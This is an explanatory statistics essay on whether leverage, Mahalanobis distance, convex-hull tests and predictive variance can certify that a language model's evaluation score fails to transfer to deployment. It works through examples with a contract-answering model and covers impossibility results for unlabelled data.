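# Can regression diagnostics certify that an AI evaluation's results fail to transfer to deployment?

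## What would have to be certified

An AI evaluation is a test that developers run on a model, usually before release, to estimate how well or how safely it will work for users. Regression diagnostics are calculations on a fitted regression that identify which data points shape the fit and which new inputs the regression has little data for. Both are relevant to the problem that users ask questions outside the limited set a test covers.

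Suppose a company sells a language model that answers questions about contracts, and advertises 90% accuracy because the model got 900 of 1,000 test questions right. The owner wants to know whether that figure holds for customers' prompts. Nobody has graded the answers customers received, but the prompts are on file, and a statistician could compute how far each one lies from the test questions. Whether the owner can learn anything about the 90% from a large distance depends on what the statistician fitted and how strong a statement the owner needs.

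### Scores and the transfer gap

The 1,000 questions are the evaluation set, a fixed collection of test items on which the company scores the model before use. Customers' prompts are deployment inputs, which also include whole conversations and the state of any tools the model can call, such as a half-edited file. The two often differ by design. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers pick many test prompts because they are difficult or likely to provoke a failure.

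The score is the share of items on which the model succeeds. *New Report*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology released in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, meaning performance on these particular questions, from generalized accuracy, meaning performance across the wider universe of similar questions. A score of 90% can be read as either, but as generalized accuracy it is an estimate. If the 1,000 questions are a random draw from that universe, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), a little under one percentage point, and a 95% interval runs from about 88% to 92%. The interval applies to accuracy on customers' prompts only if those prompts come from the same universe in the same proportions.

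The transfer gap is the model's score on the evaluation set minus its score on deployment inputs. If the model succeeds on 90% of the evaluation set and 82% of customers' prompts, the gap is 8 points. The gap is negative if the model does better on customers' prompts than on the evaluation set.

A gap can arise in two ways. Suppose that 800 of the test questions concern short contracts, where the model succeeds 95% of the time, and 200 concern long ones, where it succeeds 70% of the time, which gives the 90% test score. Now suppose that 70% of customers' questions concern long contracts, and that the model's success rate on each kind stays the same. The deployment score is 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 70%, or 77.5%. This is covariate shift, a change in which inputs occur while the chance of success on each input stays the same. Suppose instead that customers send short and long contracts in the same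 proportions as the test, but many of their short contracts are poor scans, and success on short contracts falls to 85%. The deployment score is then 82%. If the company records only length, this is conditional shift, a change in the chance of success on inputs with the same recorded features.

In symbols, let p(x) be the share of evaluation items with recorded features x, let q(x) be the share of deployment inputs with those features, and let s_E(x) and s_D(x) be the chances of success on such inputs in the evaluation and in deployment. Then

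transfer gap = Σ [p(x) − q(x)] s_E(x) + Σ q(x) [s_E(x) − s_D(x)].

The left-hand sum is the part due to covariate shift, and the right-hand sum is the part due to conditional shift. Real cases involve both. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, describe a model that predicts whether a person has a job. It is right 70% of the time in West Virginia, where its training data come from, and 61% in Maryland. Its accuracy may be lower in Maryland because more people there belong to groups the model already found hard to predict, or because people with the same recorded demographics have different chances of employment in the two states.

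The split also depends on what the analyst records. If the company starts recording scan quality, and the evaluation set contains enough scans, the drop on scanned contracts moves from the conditional part of the gap to the covariate part. If the evaluation set contains no scans, the analyst cannot estimate s_E(x) for them from the test. Cai and colleagues therefore compare chances of success only over inputs that are common in both settings.

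When conditional shift is absent, the evaluation data can be reweighted to estimate performance in deployment. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) defines a deployment-weighted score in which each graded item counts in proportion to q(x)/p(x). In the contract example, a question about a long contract gets a weight of 3.5 and a question about a short one gets 0.375. The weighted score is 77.5%, and calculating it requires no graded answers from customers. The calculation does require every kind of deployment input to occur in the evaluation set. It also assumes that the success rate within each kind is the same in deployment, a condition that Zhang and colleagues include in the definition of their target.

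### Which regression the leverage belongs to

Leverage, the best known of the diagnostics, is x'(X'X)^-1 x, where X is a table of the fitted data with one row for each data point and one column for each feature. It measures how far a feature vector x is from the fitted data, in units set by the data's spread. Leverage "depends only on X", not on the outcomes (Hoaglin and Welsch, 1978, *The Hat Matrix in Regression and ANOVA*).

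Their worked example shows how strongly leverage depends on the choice of X. They regress the strength of ten wooden beams on specific gravity and moisture content. Beam 4 has a leverage of 0.604, just over their rule-of-thumb cutoff of 0.6, because it is the only beam that combines a fairly low specific gravity with a low moisture content. If the regression uses specific gravity alone, beam 4's leverage drops to about 0.18, slightly below the average for that fit. A claim that an input has high leverage is therefore incomplete until the analyst names the regression. For a language model there are at least three candidate regressions, and a flag, meaning a leverage value above the cutoff, means something different under each.

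The most natural candidate is a score predictor, a regression that the analyst fits to the evaluation items, with features of each question as the columns of X and the model's success or failure as the outcome. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "assessor" for a function that estimates the probability of success from an item's features. It trains assessors on one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, and tests them on both that benchmark and another, BIG-Bench-Hard. The features can be almost anything. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) compares an assessor built on 18 ratings of what a task demands, plus a rating of how hard the answer is to guess, with one built on averaged word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words). Both are random forests, which combine many decision trees and have no matrix X'X to invert,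 so an analyst who wants to compute leverage would have to fit a linear or logistic model to the same features.

A flag from a score predictor means that the prompt combines features in a way that is rare or absent in the evaluation set. If the longest contract in that set has 40 pages and a customer uploads a 300-page lease, the predictor still returns a chance of success, but it does so by extending a fitted line far past the last data point.

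Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, describe a predictor of this general kind, built for a NeurIPS 2026 competition in which contestants forecast whether an AI system will answer each question of an unseen benchmark correctly. A language model helped mostly through its guess at how strong the named system is. Its ratings of individual questions helped less, and on four of five large benchmarks they explained only 7 to 42% of the differences between questions. For an owner with a single model, the system's name is the same in every row of X, so only the differences between questions are left to fit.

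The analyst could also examine the language model's hidden state, the vector of internal activations that it computes for a text. A probe is a small linear classifier trained to predict some property from hidden states. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, trained one on 444 programming tasks to predict whether the code that the model was about to write would pass its tests. The probe used the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state at the end of each prompt. In pairs of held-out tasks, one that the model passed and one that it failed, the probe gave the passed task the higher score 88% of the time, compared with 66% for a prediction based on prompt length alone.

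The rows of X here are the hidden states from the probe's training tasks. If those tasks are the evaluation set, the probe is a score predictor with unusual features. If they are other tasks, a flag marks a prompt as unusual relative to those tasks, not to the evaluation set. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained probes on trivia questions and found that they also predicted success on quite different knowledge datasets. A customer's prompt that is far from the trivia has high leverage in that probe, whether or not it resembles anything in the company's evaluation set.

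Language models also contain linear layers, including the last one, which turns a hidden state into scores for the next word. The corresponding X would hold hidden states from the training text, which the owner of a deployed model seldom has. A flag would mean that the prompt is unlike the training text. The outcome in that regression is the next word, rather than whether an answer about a lease is correct.

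Finally, the analyst may not model an outcome at all. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) fits a Gaussian distribution to the embeddings of training texts. It then measures how far a new input lies from that distribution using the Mahalanobis distance, which scales distance by the spread of the data. An analyst can do the same with the embeddings of the evaluation items. A flag then means only that the prompt's embedding is unusual among those items, because the analyst has made no prediction that the flag could cast doubt on.

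A Mahalanobis distance and a regression that predicts scores can flag exactly the same prompts. For the same features and reference items, leverage in an ordinary linear regression with an intercept is a rescaled squared Mahalanobis distance. But the regression also uses outcomes, so the analyst can combine leverage with the scatter of the outcomes around the fit to calculate how imprecise a prediction is, which a distance alone doesn't allow.

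### Four claims

Suppose the owner of the contract model can accept a deployment score up to 3 points below the advertised one. She might want to establish any of the following.

1. This input is unlike the evaluation items.
2. The prediction of success for this input is imprecise.
3. The score transfers: the transfer gap is at most 3 points.
4. The score fails to transfer: the transfer gap is more than 3 points.

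Claims 1 and 2 are about a single prompt, while claims 3 and 4 are about deployment inputs as a whole. A question in Portuguese is unlike an evaluation set in English, but the model may answer it just as well. A predicted success rate of 60% with an interval from 20% to 95% is imprecise, but the true rate may be 95%.

The number of prompts a diagnostic flags does not determine the transfer gap, which is the evaluation score minus the deployment score. Suppose a model scores 90% on the evaluation, and a diagnostic flags 10% of customers' prompts. If the model also succeeds on 90% of the unflagged prompts, its deployment score could be anywhere from 81%, if it fails on every flagged prompt, to 91%, if it succeeds on all of them. The gap could therefore be anywhere from 9 points to minus 1.

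Claims 3 and 4 are exact opposites, so one of them is true, but the evidence may establish neither. If the best available interval for the gap runs from 0 to 8 points, the owner cannot say whether the score transfers within her margin. A lack of proof for claim 3 is not proof of claim 4, though the two are easy to confuse, particularly in a safety review. Treating an unsupported score as a failed one can be a sensible precaution there, but it is a decision about where the burden of proof lies.

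### What makes a statement a certificate

Here, a certificate is a statement about the transfer gap that is guaranteed to hold with a stated probability under stated assumptions. The owner's certificate might read, "The gap exceeds 3 points, with an error probability of at most 5%, assuming these graded prompts are a random sample of customers' prompts." The error probability is the highest chance, across all situations the assumptions allow, that the procedure issues a false statement.

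Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a related example from safety testing about the rate of harmful answers. If a model produces harm on at least 1% of prompts, the chance that 299 independent prompts all come back clean is at most 0.99^299, just under 5%. An evaluator who declares the rate to be below 1% after 299 clean results will be wrong less than 5% of the time when the rate is 1% or higher. This example has all the parts of a certificate, including the assumptions that trials are independent and that a fixed rule determines which answers are harmful. The guarantee applies to prompts like those in the test, and Kaur lists the need for test inputs to represent the deployment distribution as a separate requirement.

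The choice of cutoff for a diagnostic does not determine how often an analyst would be wrong in announcing a transfer gap above 3 points. An analyst may set the cutoff so that it flags only 5% of the evaluation items, and then find that it flags 40% of customers' prompts. The 5% is a false-alarm rate for claim 1, which is how often the diagnostic would flag a prompt drawn from the same source as the evaluation items.

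Evidence can also be useful without certifying that results fail to transfer. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) reports that natural shifts in users' prompts correlate with lower performance after deployment. This correlation gives a model's owner a reason to examine unfamiliar prompts more closely, but it doesn't limit how often she would be wrong if she concluded that her model's score had failed to transfer.

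Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, use the older term external validity for whether evidence extends to the people, circumstances, periods and workflows in which a system will operate, and they hold that accuracy figures alone cannot settle it. Much of the argument will depend on the assumptions that link evaluation to deployment. An assumption may be impossible to check with the data at hand, or it may be testable at modest expense. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, test such an assumption for cheap automatic graders. They calibrate the grader on a small set of trusted labels, then collect a few more in each new setting to see whether the calibration still holds on average. Where it does not, they recalibrate or make no claim about the level of the score.

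## How leverage, distance, hulls and predictive variance mark a supported region

A diagnostic with a cutoff flags some of the possible inputs, and the rest form its supported region. Most of these diagnostics come from the algebra of least squares, which suits outcomes on a continuous scale. We therefore begin with a version of the contract company whose graders mark each answer from 0 to 100, and return to pass/fail grading afterwards.

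### Leverage from least squares

A statistician has marks for n evaluation items and builds the table X with p columns, one for each feature plus a column of ones for the intercept. The linear model is

y = Xβ + ε,

where y holds the marks, β the unknown coefficients, and ε independent errors with mean zero and variance σ². Least squares chooses the coefficients b that minimise the sum of squared differences between y and Xb. Setting the derivative of that sum to zero gives X'Xb = X'y, so

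b = (X'X)^-1 X'y, and ŷ = Xb = X(X'X)^-1 X'y = Hy.

H is called the hat matrix because it turns the actual marks y into the fitted marks ŷ, or "y-hat". Hoaglin and Welsch credit the name to the statistician John Tukey. Each fitted mark is a weighted sum of all n actual marks. The diagonal entry h_ii, which equals x_i'(X'X)^-1 x_i, is the weight of item i's actual mark in its own fitted mark, and is called the item's leverage. If an item has a leverage of 0.6, raising its actual mark by 10 points raises its fitted mark by 6.

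The leverages of the fitted items always add up to p. Their sum is the trace of H, and the trace of a product stays the same when the last factor moves to the front:

tr[X(X'X)^-1 X'] = tr[(X'X)^-1 X'X] = tr(I_p) = p.

The average leverage is therefore p/n. Because H is symmetric and HH = H, h_ii = h_ii² + Σ h_ij², where the sum is over the other items. So h_ii ≥ h_ii², which means no fitted item can have a leverage above 1. According to the lecture notes *Leverage*, no leverage falls below 1/n if the model has an intercept, and if r items have identical features, each has a leverage of at most 1/r.

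A new input's leverage can exceed 1, the upper limit for fitted items, because its mark played no part in the fit. Hoaglin and Welsch's formulas for leaving out a data point imply that an item with leverage h in the full fit would have leverage h/(1 − h) as a new input to a regression on the remaining items. In their wood example, beam 4's leverage would rise from 0.604 to 1.53. No fitted beam can have leverage that high, so an analyst who met beam 4 as a new input would call it an extrapolation, although it came from the same batch as the other nine.

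### Distance and predictive variance

Bartley, Hanks and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying and characterizing extrapolation in multivariate response data*, derive the exact rescaling that links leverage to Mahalanobis distance. Subtract from each feature its mean, which leaves every leverage unchanged. The column of ones is then orthogonal to the feature columns, and X'X splits into two blocks: the number n, and (n − 1)S, where S is the sample covariance matrix of the features. Inverting each block separately gives

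h = 1/n + d²/(n − 1), where d² = (x − x̄)'S^-1(x − x̄).

The quantity d² is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean x̄, and rearranging gives d² = (n − 1)(h − 1/n).

Leverage also determines how precise a prediction is. The coefficients b have covariance matrix σ²(X'X)^-1, so the prediction x_0'b for a new input x_0 has variance σ²h_0, where h_0 is that input's leverage. This variance measures uncertainty about the average mark on many inputs with the same features. A single new mark also has its own error, independent of the fit, so the difference between that mark and the prediction has variance σ²(1 + h_0). Both formulas assume that the linear model is correct, so they omit the bias that arises when it is not.

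### Ordinary values in an unusual combination

The statistician now fits a regression to 100 evaluation items with two features, the length of the contract and the number of clauses in it. She standardises both, so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Longer contracts have more clauses, and the correlation is 0.9. For features x_1 and x_2,

d² = (x_1² − 1.8 x_1 x_2 + x_2²)/0.19.

One customer uploads a long contract with many clauses, at (2, 2). Another uploads an equally long contract with very few clauses, at (2, −2). The table uses a σ of 10 marks.

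| | (2, 2) | (2, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 0.8/0.19 = 4.2 | 15.2/0.19 = 80 |
| Leverage | 0.01 + 4.2/99 ≈ 0.05 | 0.01 + 80/99 ≈ 0.82 |
| Standard error of the average mark | 2.3 | 9.0 |
| Standard error for a single new mark | 10.3 | 13.5 |

A common cutoff is 3p/n, which is 0.09 here because p is 3, counting the intercept. Only the contract at (2, −2) exceeds it. Its length and clause count are each within the range of the evaluation items, so checking one feature at a time would miss the problem. *Leverage* calls such cases hidden extrapolation for this reason. With two features, a scatterplot would reveal the problem, but with twenty, an unusual combination may not show in a plot of any pair.

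Ash, Lancaster and Gotwalt (2022), in *A Method for Controlling Extrapolation when Visualizing and Optimizing the Prediction Profiles*, fitted a linear regression that predicts the progression of diabetes from ten measurements on each patient. They then used software to search for the combination of measurements with the highest predicted value. The result had high LDL cholesterol and low total cholesterol, which is impossible because LDL is part of the total. The leverage at that point was 8.62, while the highest among the patients used to fit the model was 0.18.

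The contract example also shows why the share of flagged prompts is a poor guide to how precisely the deployment score is predicted. If half of the customers' contracts are at (2, −2) and half at (−2, 2), every contract has a leverage of 0.82. But the average prediction equals the prediction at the average feature vector, (0, 0), where the leverage is 0.01 and the standard error is 1 mark. Errors in the two slopes push the two groups' predictions in opposite directions and cancel. This cancellation depends entirely on the relationship being linear, and there are no evaluation items near either group to confirm that it is.

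### Where the cutoffs come from

Hoaglin and Welsch's rule of thumb is a cutoff of 2p/n, twice the average leverage, which they based on experience without giving a derivation. Belsley, Kuh and Welsch adopted it in their 1980 book *Regression Diagnostics*. Software often uses three times the average instead. Minitab's *Methods and formulas for diagnostic measures in Fit Regression Model* gives the cutoff as the smaller of 3p/n and 0.99, and JMP's *Statistical Details for Extrapolation Control Metrics* (2025) gives a default multiplier of 3, which users can change.

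An alternative is to compare a new input's leverage with the largest leverage among the fitted items. Conn, Johnson and Boveng (2015), in *On Extrapolating Past the Range of Observed Data When Making Statistical Predictions*, trace this idea to a 1979 paper by R. Dennis Cook on influential observations in linear regression. They extend it to models without a simple hat matrix by replacing leverage with predictive variance. An input then counts as an extrapolation if the variance of its predicted mean is larger than at every data point used in the fit. In ordinary linear regression this variance is σ² times the leverage, so the two versions flag the same inputs.

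Bartley and colleagues adapt the variance rule to models that predict several outcomes at once, such as a model that predicts graders' scores for both accuracy and safety. The predictive variance is then a matrix, which they reduce to a single number by taking its trace or determinant. As a cutoff, they consider both the maximum in-sample value and a quantile, such as the 95th percentile, which prevents a single extreme item from setting the boundary.

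Cook, like Hoaglin and Welsch, was looking for data points whose outcomes have an outsized effect on the fit. Hoaglin and Welsch treat high leverage as a reason to examine a point, along with its residual, and they warn against discarding points automatically. A cutoff used this way needs no particular error rate, because the analyst will examine each flagged point anyway. But an analyst who applies the same cutoff to thousands of ungraded prompts needs to know how often it flags ordinary ones.

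If the features follow a multivariate normal distribution, the rate can be calculated from a formula given by Ash and colleagues. For k features, the d² of a new input from the same source is (n + 1)(n − 1)k/[n(n − k)] times a variable with an F distribution on k and n − k degrees of freedom. For the 100 contracts with two features, the formula gives the following results.

| Cutoff | Leverage | Share of new inputs from the same source that it flags |
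|---|---|---|
| 2p/n | 0.06 | about 9% |
| Chosen for a 5% rate | 0.074 | 5% |
| 3p/n | 0.09 | about 2% |
| Largest fitted leverage | typically about 0.1 | 1 to 2% |

The false-alarm rate of a given rule also changes with the number of features. With 1,000 items and two normally distributed features, the 2p/n rule flags about 8% of new inputs from the same source, but with 20 features it flags about half a percent. An analyst who adds features to a score predictor and keeps the same rule can therefore change the false-alarm rate unintentionally.

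A quantile cutoff flags inputs at a more predictable rate. A cutoff at the 95th percentile flags 5% of the fitted items by construction, and close to 5% of new inputs from the same source if the items greatly outnumber the features. A quantile cutoff is therefore the best choice for an analyst who wants a known error rate when claiming that an input is unlike the evaluation items, but it gives no error rate for claiming that the score fails to transfer.

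### The convex hull

*The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (King and Zeng, 2006) counts an input as an interpolation if it lies in the convex hull of the data, the smallest convex set that contains every data point, and as an extrapolation if it lies outside. This definition doesn't require fitting a regression. With one feature, the hull is the interval from the smallest value to the largest. With two, it is a polygon whose corners are data points, and with three, it is the shape of shrink-wrap pulled tight around the points.

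Drawing the hull becomes impractical as features are added. King and Zeng put the number of its faces on the order of n^(k/2) for n points and k features, which for 1,000 items and 10 features is 10^15. Their solution is to test membership without finding the hull. An input x_0 is in the hull exactly when it is a weighted average of the data points, so the computer looks for weights γ_1, ..., γ_n that satisfy

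γ_i ≥ 0, Σ γ_i = 1, Σ γ_i x_i = x_0.

This is a linear programming problem with k + 1 equations and nothing to minimise. Standard software first searches for a feasible solution, so it can stop once it finds one or establishes that none exists. King and Zeng report that the test takes seconds even with very many variables.

The search can fail for the contract at (2, −2). Its standardised length exceeds its standardised clause count by 4, while the standard deviation of this difference among the evaluation items is √(2 − 1.8), or about 0.45. A weighted average of items can't have a larger difference than the item with the largest one. So unless some evaluation item has a difference of at least 4, no weighted average of the items equals (2, −2), and the contract lies outside the hull.

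King and Zeng advise caution outside the hull because the answer there depends more on the choice of model. They prove that if two models agree at the centre of the data and their slopes never exceed L_1 and L_2, then at distance D from the centre their predictions differ by at most (L_1 + L_2)D. This bound grows with distance, but it is only an upper limit, so two reasonable models may still agree about a distant input, and both may be right.

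Every input that the largest-leverage rule flags lies outside the hull. Leverage is a convex quadratic function of x, so the leverage of a weighted average of items is at most the weighted average of their leverages, and therefore at most the largest of them. The unflagged inputs form an ellipsoid that contains the whole hull.

A point can have leverage no higher than the maximum in the evaluation set and still lie outside the hull. Suppose an evaluation set has four contracts, with 20, 25, 30 and 65 pages. The mean is 35 pages, and the longest contract has a leverage of 0.97. Because leverage depends only on the distance from the mean, the largest-leverage rule leaves everything from 5 to 65 pages unflagged. A 10-page contract is half as long as the shortest item and so outside the hull, but its leverage is only 0.75. Conn and colleagues and Bartley and colleagues both write that a point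 is within the hull whenever its leverage is no higher than the maximum, which this example contradicts. Here the one long contract extends the supported region below 20 pages, where the set has no items.

### Gaps in the middle of the data

Neither the hull nor the ellipsoid reveals an empty space between groups of items. Consider an evaluation set with 50 contracts of 5 pages and 50 of 45 pages, and a regression on length alone. The mean length is 25 pages, and the leverage at length x is

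h = 1/100 + (x − 25)²/40,000.

At 5 and at 45 pages the leverage is 0.02. At 25 pages it is 0.01, the lowest possible value, although the nearest evaluation item is 20 pages away. The hull runs from 5 to 45 pages, so it also includes 25. If marks rise or fall in a straight line with length, the low leverage is correct, because a line through two well-measured ends is known most precisely in the middle. But the data contain no evidence about the shape of the relationship between 5 and 45 pages.

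Hoaglin and Welsch's data on ten wooden beams have a gap of this kind. Four beams have a moisture content of 8.8 or 8.9 and five have 10.5 or more, with only beam 6, at 9.9, in between. In the regression on specific gravity and moisture, beam 6 looks best supported because it has the lowest leverage, 0.15, but it also has the largest residual. *Leverage* refits the data with the square of moisture content as an extra column, which lets the fitted relationship bend. The typical residual falls from 0.275 to 0.109, and beam 6's leverage rises to 0.62 because it is one of the few points that determine where the curve goes.

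Leverage can therefore reveal a gap if X includes columns that let the fit bend inside the gap. Conn and colleagues show this in simulated data, where a model with a squared term puts some values between widely spaced data points above the largest-leverage cutoff. However, the analyst has to choose the extra columns, and a gap will show up only if they allow a bend there.

Adding x² as a column alongside x also makes the hull test useless. A new value x_0 is then in the hull only if some weighted average of the evaluation items matches both x_0 and x_0². The weighted items would have zero variance, so every item with positive weight would have to equal x_0. Any length not already in the evaluation set would therefore count as an extrapolation, even 26 pages in a set with contracts of 25 and 27 pages. King and Zeng advise against including such terms unless the analyst knows they belong in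 the model, because unnecessary ones can produce false alarms.

To find gaps, King and Zeng supplement the hull with a distance to individual data points, based on a measure by the statistician John Gower. For two points i and j with K features,

G² = (1/K) Σ |x_ik − x_jk|/r_k,

where r_k is the range of feature k in the data. A value of 0.3 means that the two points are, on average, 30% of the way across the data from each other. The 25-page contract is 0.5 away from every evaluation item. Where gaps are a serious risk, King and Zeng suggest treating a point as unsupported if too few data points lie within about 0.1 of it, a figure they offer as an example. The 25-page contract has none.

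In 2022, Ash and colleagues, who built the extrapolation warnings in JMP, left extrapolation between clusters for future work. By 2025, JMP's documentation included a nearest-neighbour option that measures the distance from a new point to the closest data point. It sets the cutoff from the mean and standard deviation of the distances between data points and their own neighbours. A check like this is a sensible addition to leverage when an evaluation set mixes several kinds of task.

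### Pass/fail outcomes

The contract company's real test marks each answer as right or wrong. The usual score predictor for such data is a logistic regression, which models the logit of the probability of success π, log[π/(1 − π)], as a linear function x'β of the features. The estimated coefficients have a covariance matrix of approximately (X'WX)^-1, where W is a diagonal matrix with entry π_i(1 − π_i) for item i. The predicted logit at x_0 therefore has a variance of about x_0'(X'WX)^-1 x_0. Like leverage, this variance eventually grows as x_0 moves away from the data.

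The variance of the predicted probability behaves differently. A small change in the logit changes the probability by π(1 − π) times as much, so by the approximation that statisticians call the delta method,

var(π̂) ≈ [π(1 − π)]² × var(predicted logit).

The multiplier π(1 − π) is largest at a probability of one half and approaches zero as the probability nears zero or one. An input far from the data often has an extreme predicted logit because the fitted line keeps rising or falling with distance. The standard error of its predicted probability can then be smaller than for an input in the middle of the evaluation set.

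Suppose an evaluation item has a predicted logit of 0, with a standard error of 0.3. Its predicted probability is 0.5, with a standard error of 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075. A customer's 300-page lease has a predicted logit of 6, with a standard error of 1.5. Its predicted probability is 0.9975, with a standard error of 0.0025 × 1.5, or about 0.004. The lease's standard error is five times the evaluation item's on the logit scale, but only about a twentieth as large on the probability scale. If the analyst sets the cutoff at the largest in-sample variance of the predicted probability, the lease falls well below it and counts as supported.

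Conn and colleagues calculate predictive variance on the scale of the outcome, using the delta method or simulation. They mainly study animal counts, which they model on a log scale. To convert a standard error from the log scale to counts, the delta method multiplies it by the predicted count. The variance therefore tends to grow with the prediction, and they note that the rule will tend to catch only predictions that are too large. They leave open when the rule works for data on whether a species is present or absent, which are binary like pass/fail results.

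Computing the diagnostic before converting to probabilities avoids this problem. The analyst can use the leverage x_0'(X'X)^-1 x_0, or compare the variance of the predicted logit with the largest such variance among the evaluation items. In the example, a standard error of 1.5 stands out if no evaluation item has one much above 0.3. If the analyst instead converts the lease's 95% logit interval of roughly 3.1 to 8.9 into probabilities, it becomes 95.5% to 99.99%, which still looks precise. That apparent precision depends on the logit continuing to rise linearly up to 300 pages.

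Leverage and logit variance can disagree about inputs that resemble easy test items. An item with a 99% chance of success has a weight of about 0.01 in W, compared with 0.25 for an item with an even chance, so about 25 such easy items provide as much information about the logit as one uncertain item. A region full of easy items can therefore have low leverage but a large logit variance. A flag based on that variance may matter little for the score, since any logit between 4 and 6 means a success rate above 98%. For an unfamiliar contract with no evaluation items nearby, leverage has the advantage of not depending on the regression's estimated success rates.

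## What can be proved from unlabelled inputs

The contract company has its customers' prompts but no grades for the answers. Machine-learning theorists call such inputs unlabelled, where a label is the correct answer or, in this case, the grade. For about two decades they have studied what can be proved about performance in a new setting from unlabelled inputs in that setting and labelled data from another. Their theorems apply to leverage, hulls and any other diagnostic computed from the prompts alone.

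### Which parts of the gap need grades

The transfer gap is the sum of a covariate-shift part, Σ [p(x) − q(x)] s_E(x), and a conditional-shift part, Σ q(x) [s_E(x) − s_D(x)]. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) split the change in a model's average loss the same way in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* They first change the mix of inputs while holding the loss on each kind of input fixed, then change the losses while holding the new mix fixed.

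If the test covers every kind of input that customers send, only the conditional-shift part requires grades from customers, because it contains s_D(x).

When the test lacks some kinds of input, Cai and colleagues compare the settings only on the inputs they have in common. They use a shared distribution that weights features x in proportion to p(x)q(x)/[p(x) + q(x)], so inputs missing from either setting get no weight. Suppose 80% of the test questions concern short contracts, with 95% success, and 20% concern long ones, with 70% success. Customers' questions are 30% short, 40% long and 30% about spreadsheets, which the test doesn't cover. The shared distribution is then about 62% short and 38% long. The test results imply a score of 85.5% on it, 4.5 points below the test score of 90%. To go further, the analyst would need grades for the model's answers on both customers' contracts and their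 spreadsheets.

The part of the gap that the analyst can compute does not limit the size of the whole gap, because the parts can have opposite signs. In the earlier example where 70% of customers' questions concern long contracts, covariate shift alone lowers the score by 12.5 points. But if customers' long contracts are unusually well drafted and the model succeeds on 90% of them, the deployment score is 91.5%, which is higher than the test score.

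### Two worlds with the same evidence

Two success functions can agree on every evaluation item and differ only on deployment inputs. For example, the company's test questions and grades, its customers' prompts and the model's answers could all be the same in two worlds, while 90% of the answers to customers are right in one world and 60% in the other. A lawyer who graded some of those answers would soon learn which world is real, but any statistic computed from the prompts has the same value in both.

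If any procedure for announcing a gap of more than 3 points has at most a 5% chance of announcing one falsely, it can make that announcement at most 5% of the time in the world without a gap. Its data have the same distribution in the world with a 30-point gap, so it announces a gap at most 5% of the time there too. The company could do as well by ignoring the prompts and announcing failure at random one time in twenty. The same argument, with the two worlds swapped, applies to a procedure that announces that the score transfers.

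Several published theorems rest on this argument. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (2010), Ben-David, Luu and colleagues apply it to algorithms that learn a classifier from labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs. They construct two labellings that give opposite labels to every target input but leave the algorithm's data unchanged. Whatever classifier the algorithm produces, its error rates under the two labellings add up to 1, so one of them is at least a half.

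*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) studies the accuracy of a fixed classifier, which is closer to the company's problem. It assumes the analyst knows the labelled source distribution and the distribution of target inputs exactly. Even then, without assumptions about the classifier, the analyst can determine its target accuracy only if the assumed type of shift determines the probability of each label given each target input. The paper's example uses two normal distributions, but an example with counts can show the same thing.

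Suppose each question asks whether a contract contains a penalty clause. The test has 500 contracts with such a clause and 500 without. The model answers yes for 490 of the contracts with the clause and no for 410 of those without, so it scores 90%. It answers yes to 58% of the test questions and 90% of customers' questions. The analyst knows nothing else about the customers' contracts.

- Under covariate shift, with the model's answer as the recorded feature, a yes is still right 490 times in 580 and a no 410 times in 420. The deployment score is 0.9 × 84.5% + 0.1 × 97.6%, or about 86%.
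- Under label shift, the clause becomes more or less common, but contracts with it look the same as before, and so do contracts without it. The clause must then be in 90% of customers' contracts, because 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 18% = 90%. The deployment score is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 82%, or about 96%.

The score fails the owner's 3-point margin if we assume covariate shift, where the gap is about 4 points, but passes if we assume label shift, where the gap is about minus 6. Both assumptions fit the observed data exactly.

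*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the result for an unlimited supply of unlabelled inputs, so collecting more prompts does not help. The proof concerns classifiers that return a set of plausible labels, which must include the correct label with a given probability for every class. Any rule that meets this requirement in both of the worlds the proof considers must return needlessly large sets in one of them. Similarly, an analyst could always be correct by reporting that the deployment score is between 0% and 100%, but the report would be useless.

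Zhao (2026), in *After the Federation*, similarly concludes that a rule for choosing between models cannot guarantee both that switching models never does harm and that it brings some benefit if the rule uses only unlabelled inputs and the models' predictions. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) describes a case in which no amount of labelled source data and unlabelled target data can determine whether a classifier should rely on the horizontal or the vertical coordinate of each point.

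These results apply when the labels of deployment inputs are unrestricted. Han and colleagues note that assuming covariate shift, label shift or a limit on how much the joint distribution changes can make guarantees possible again. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) proves that even some conditional shifts are identifiable, within a restricted family. Its conditions include that every class still occurs in the new setting and that no class's feature distribution is a weighted combination of the others'. The analyst has to justify such assumptions from knowledge of the application, because the prompts alone cannot show whether the assumptions hold.

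Covariate shift is the most common assumption, but its strength depends on what the analyst records. Ben-David and colleagues place source inputs at odd multiples of a tiny number, all with label 0, and target inputs at even multiples, all with label 1. No input occurs in both settings, so covariate shift holds automatically. The two sets cover the same interval almost identically, yet the best classifier for the source is wrong on nearly every target input. The same problem arises with customers' prompts if the analyst records their full text, because hardly any repeat a test question word for word. If the analyst records only length and language, most prompts will match some test question, but covariate shift may then be false, as it was for the scanned contracts.

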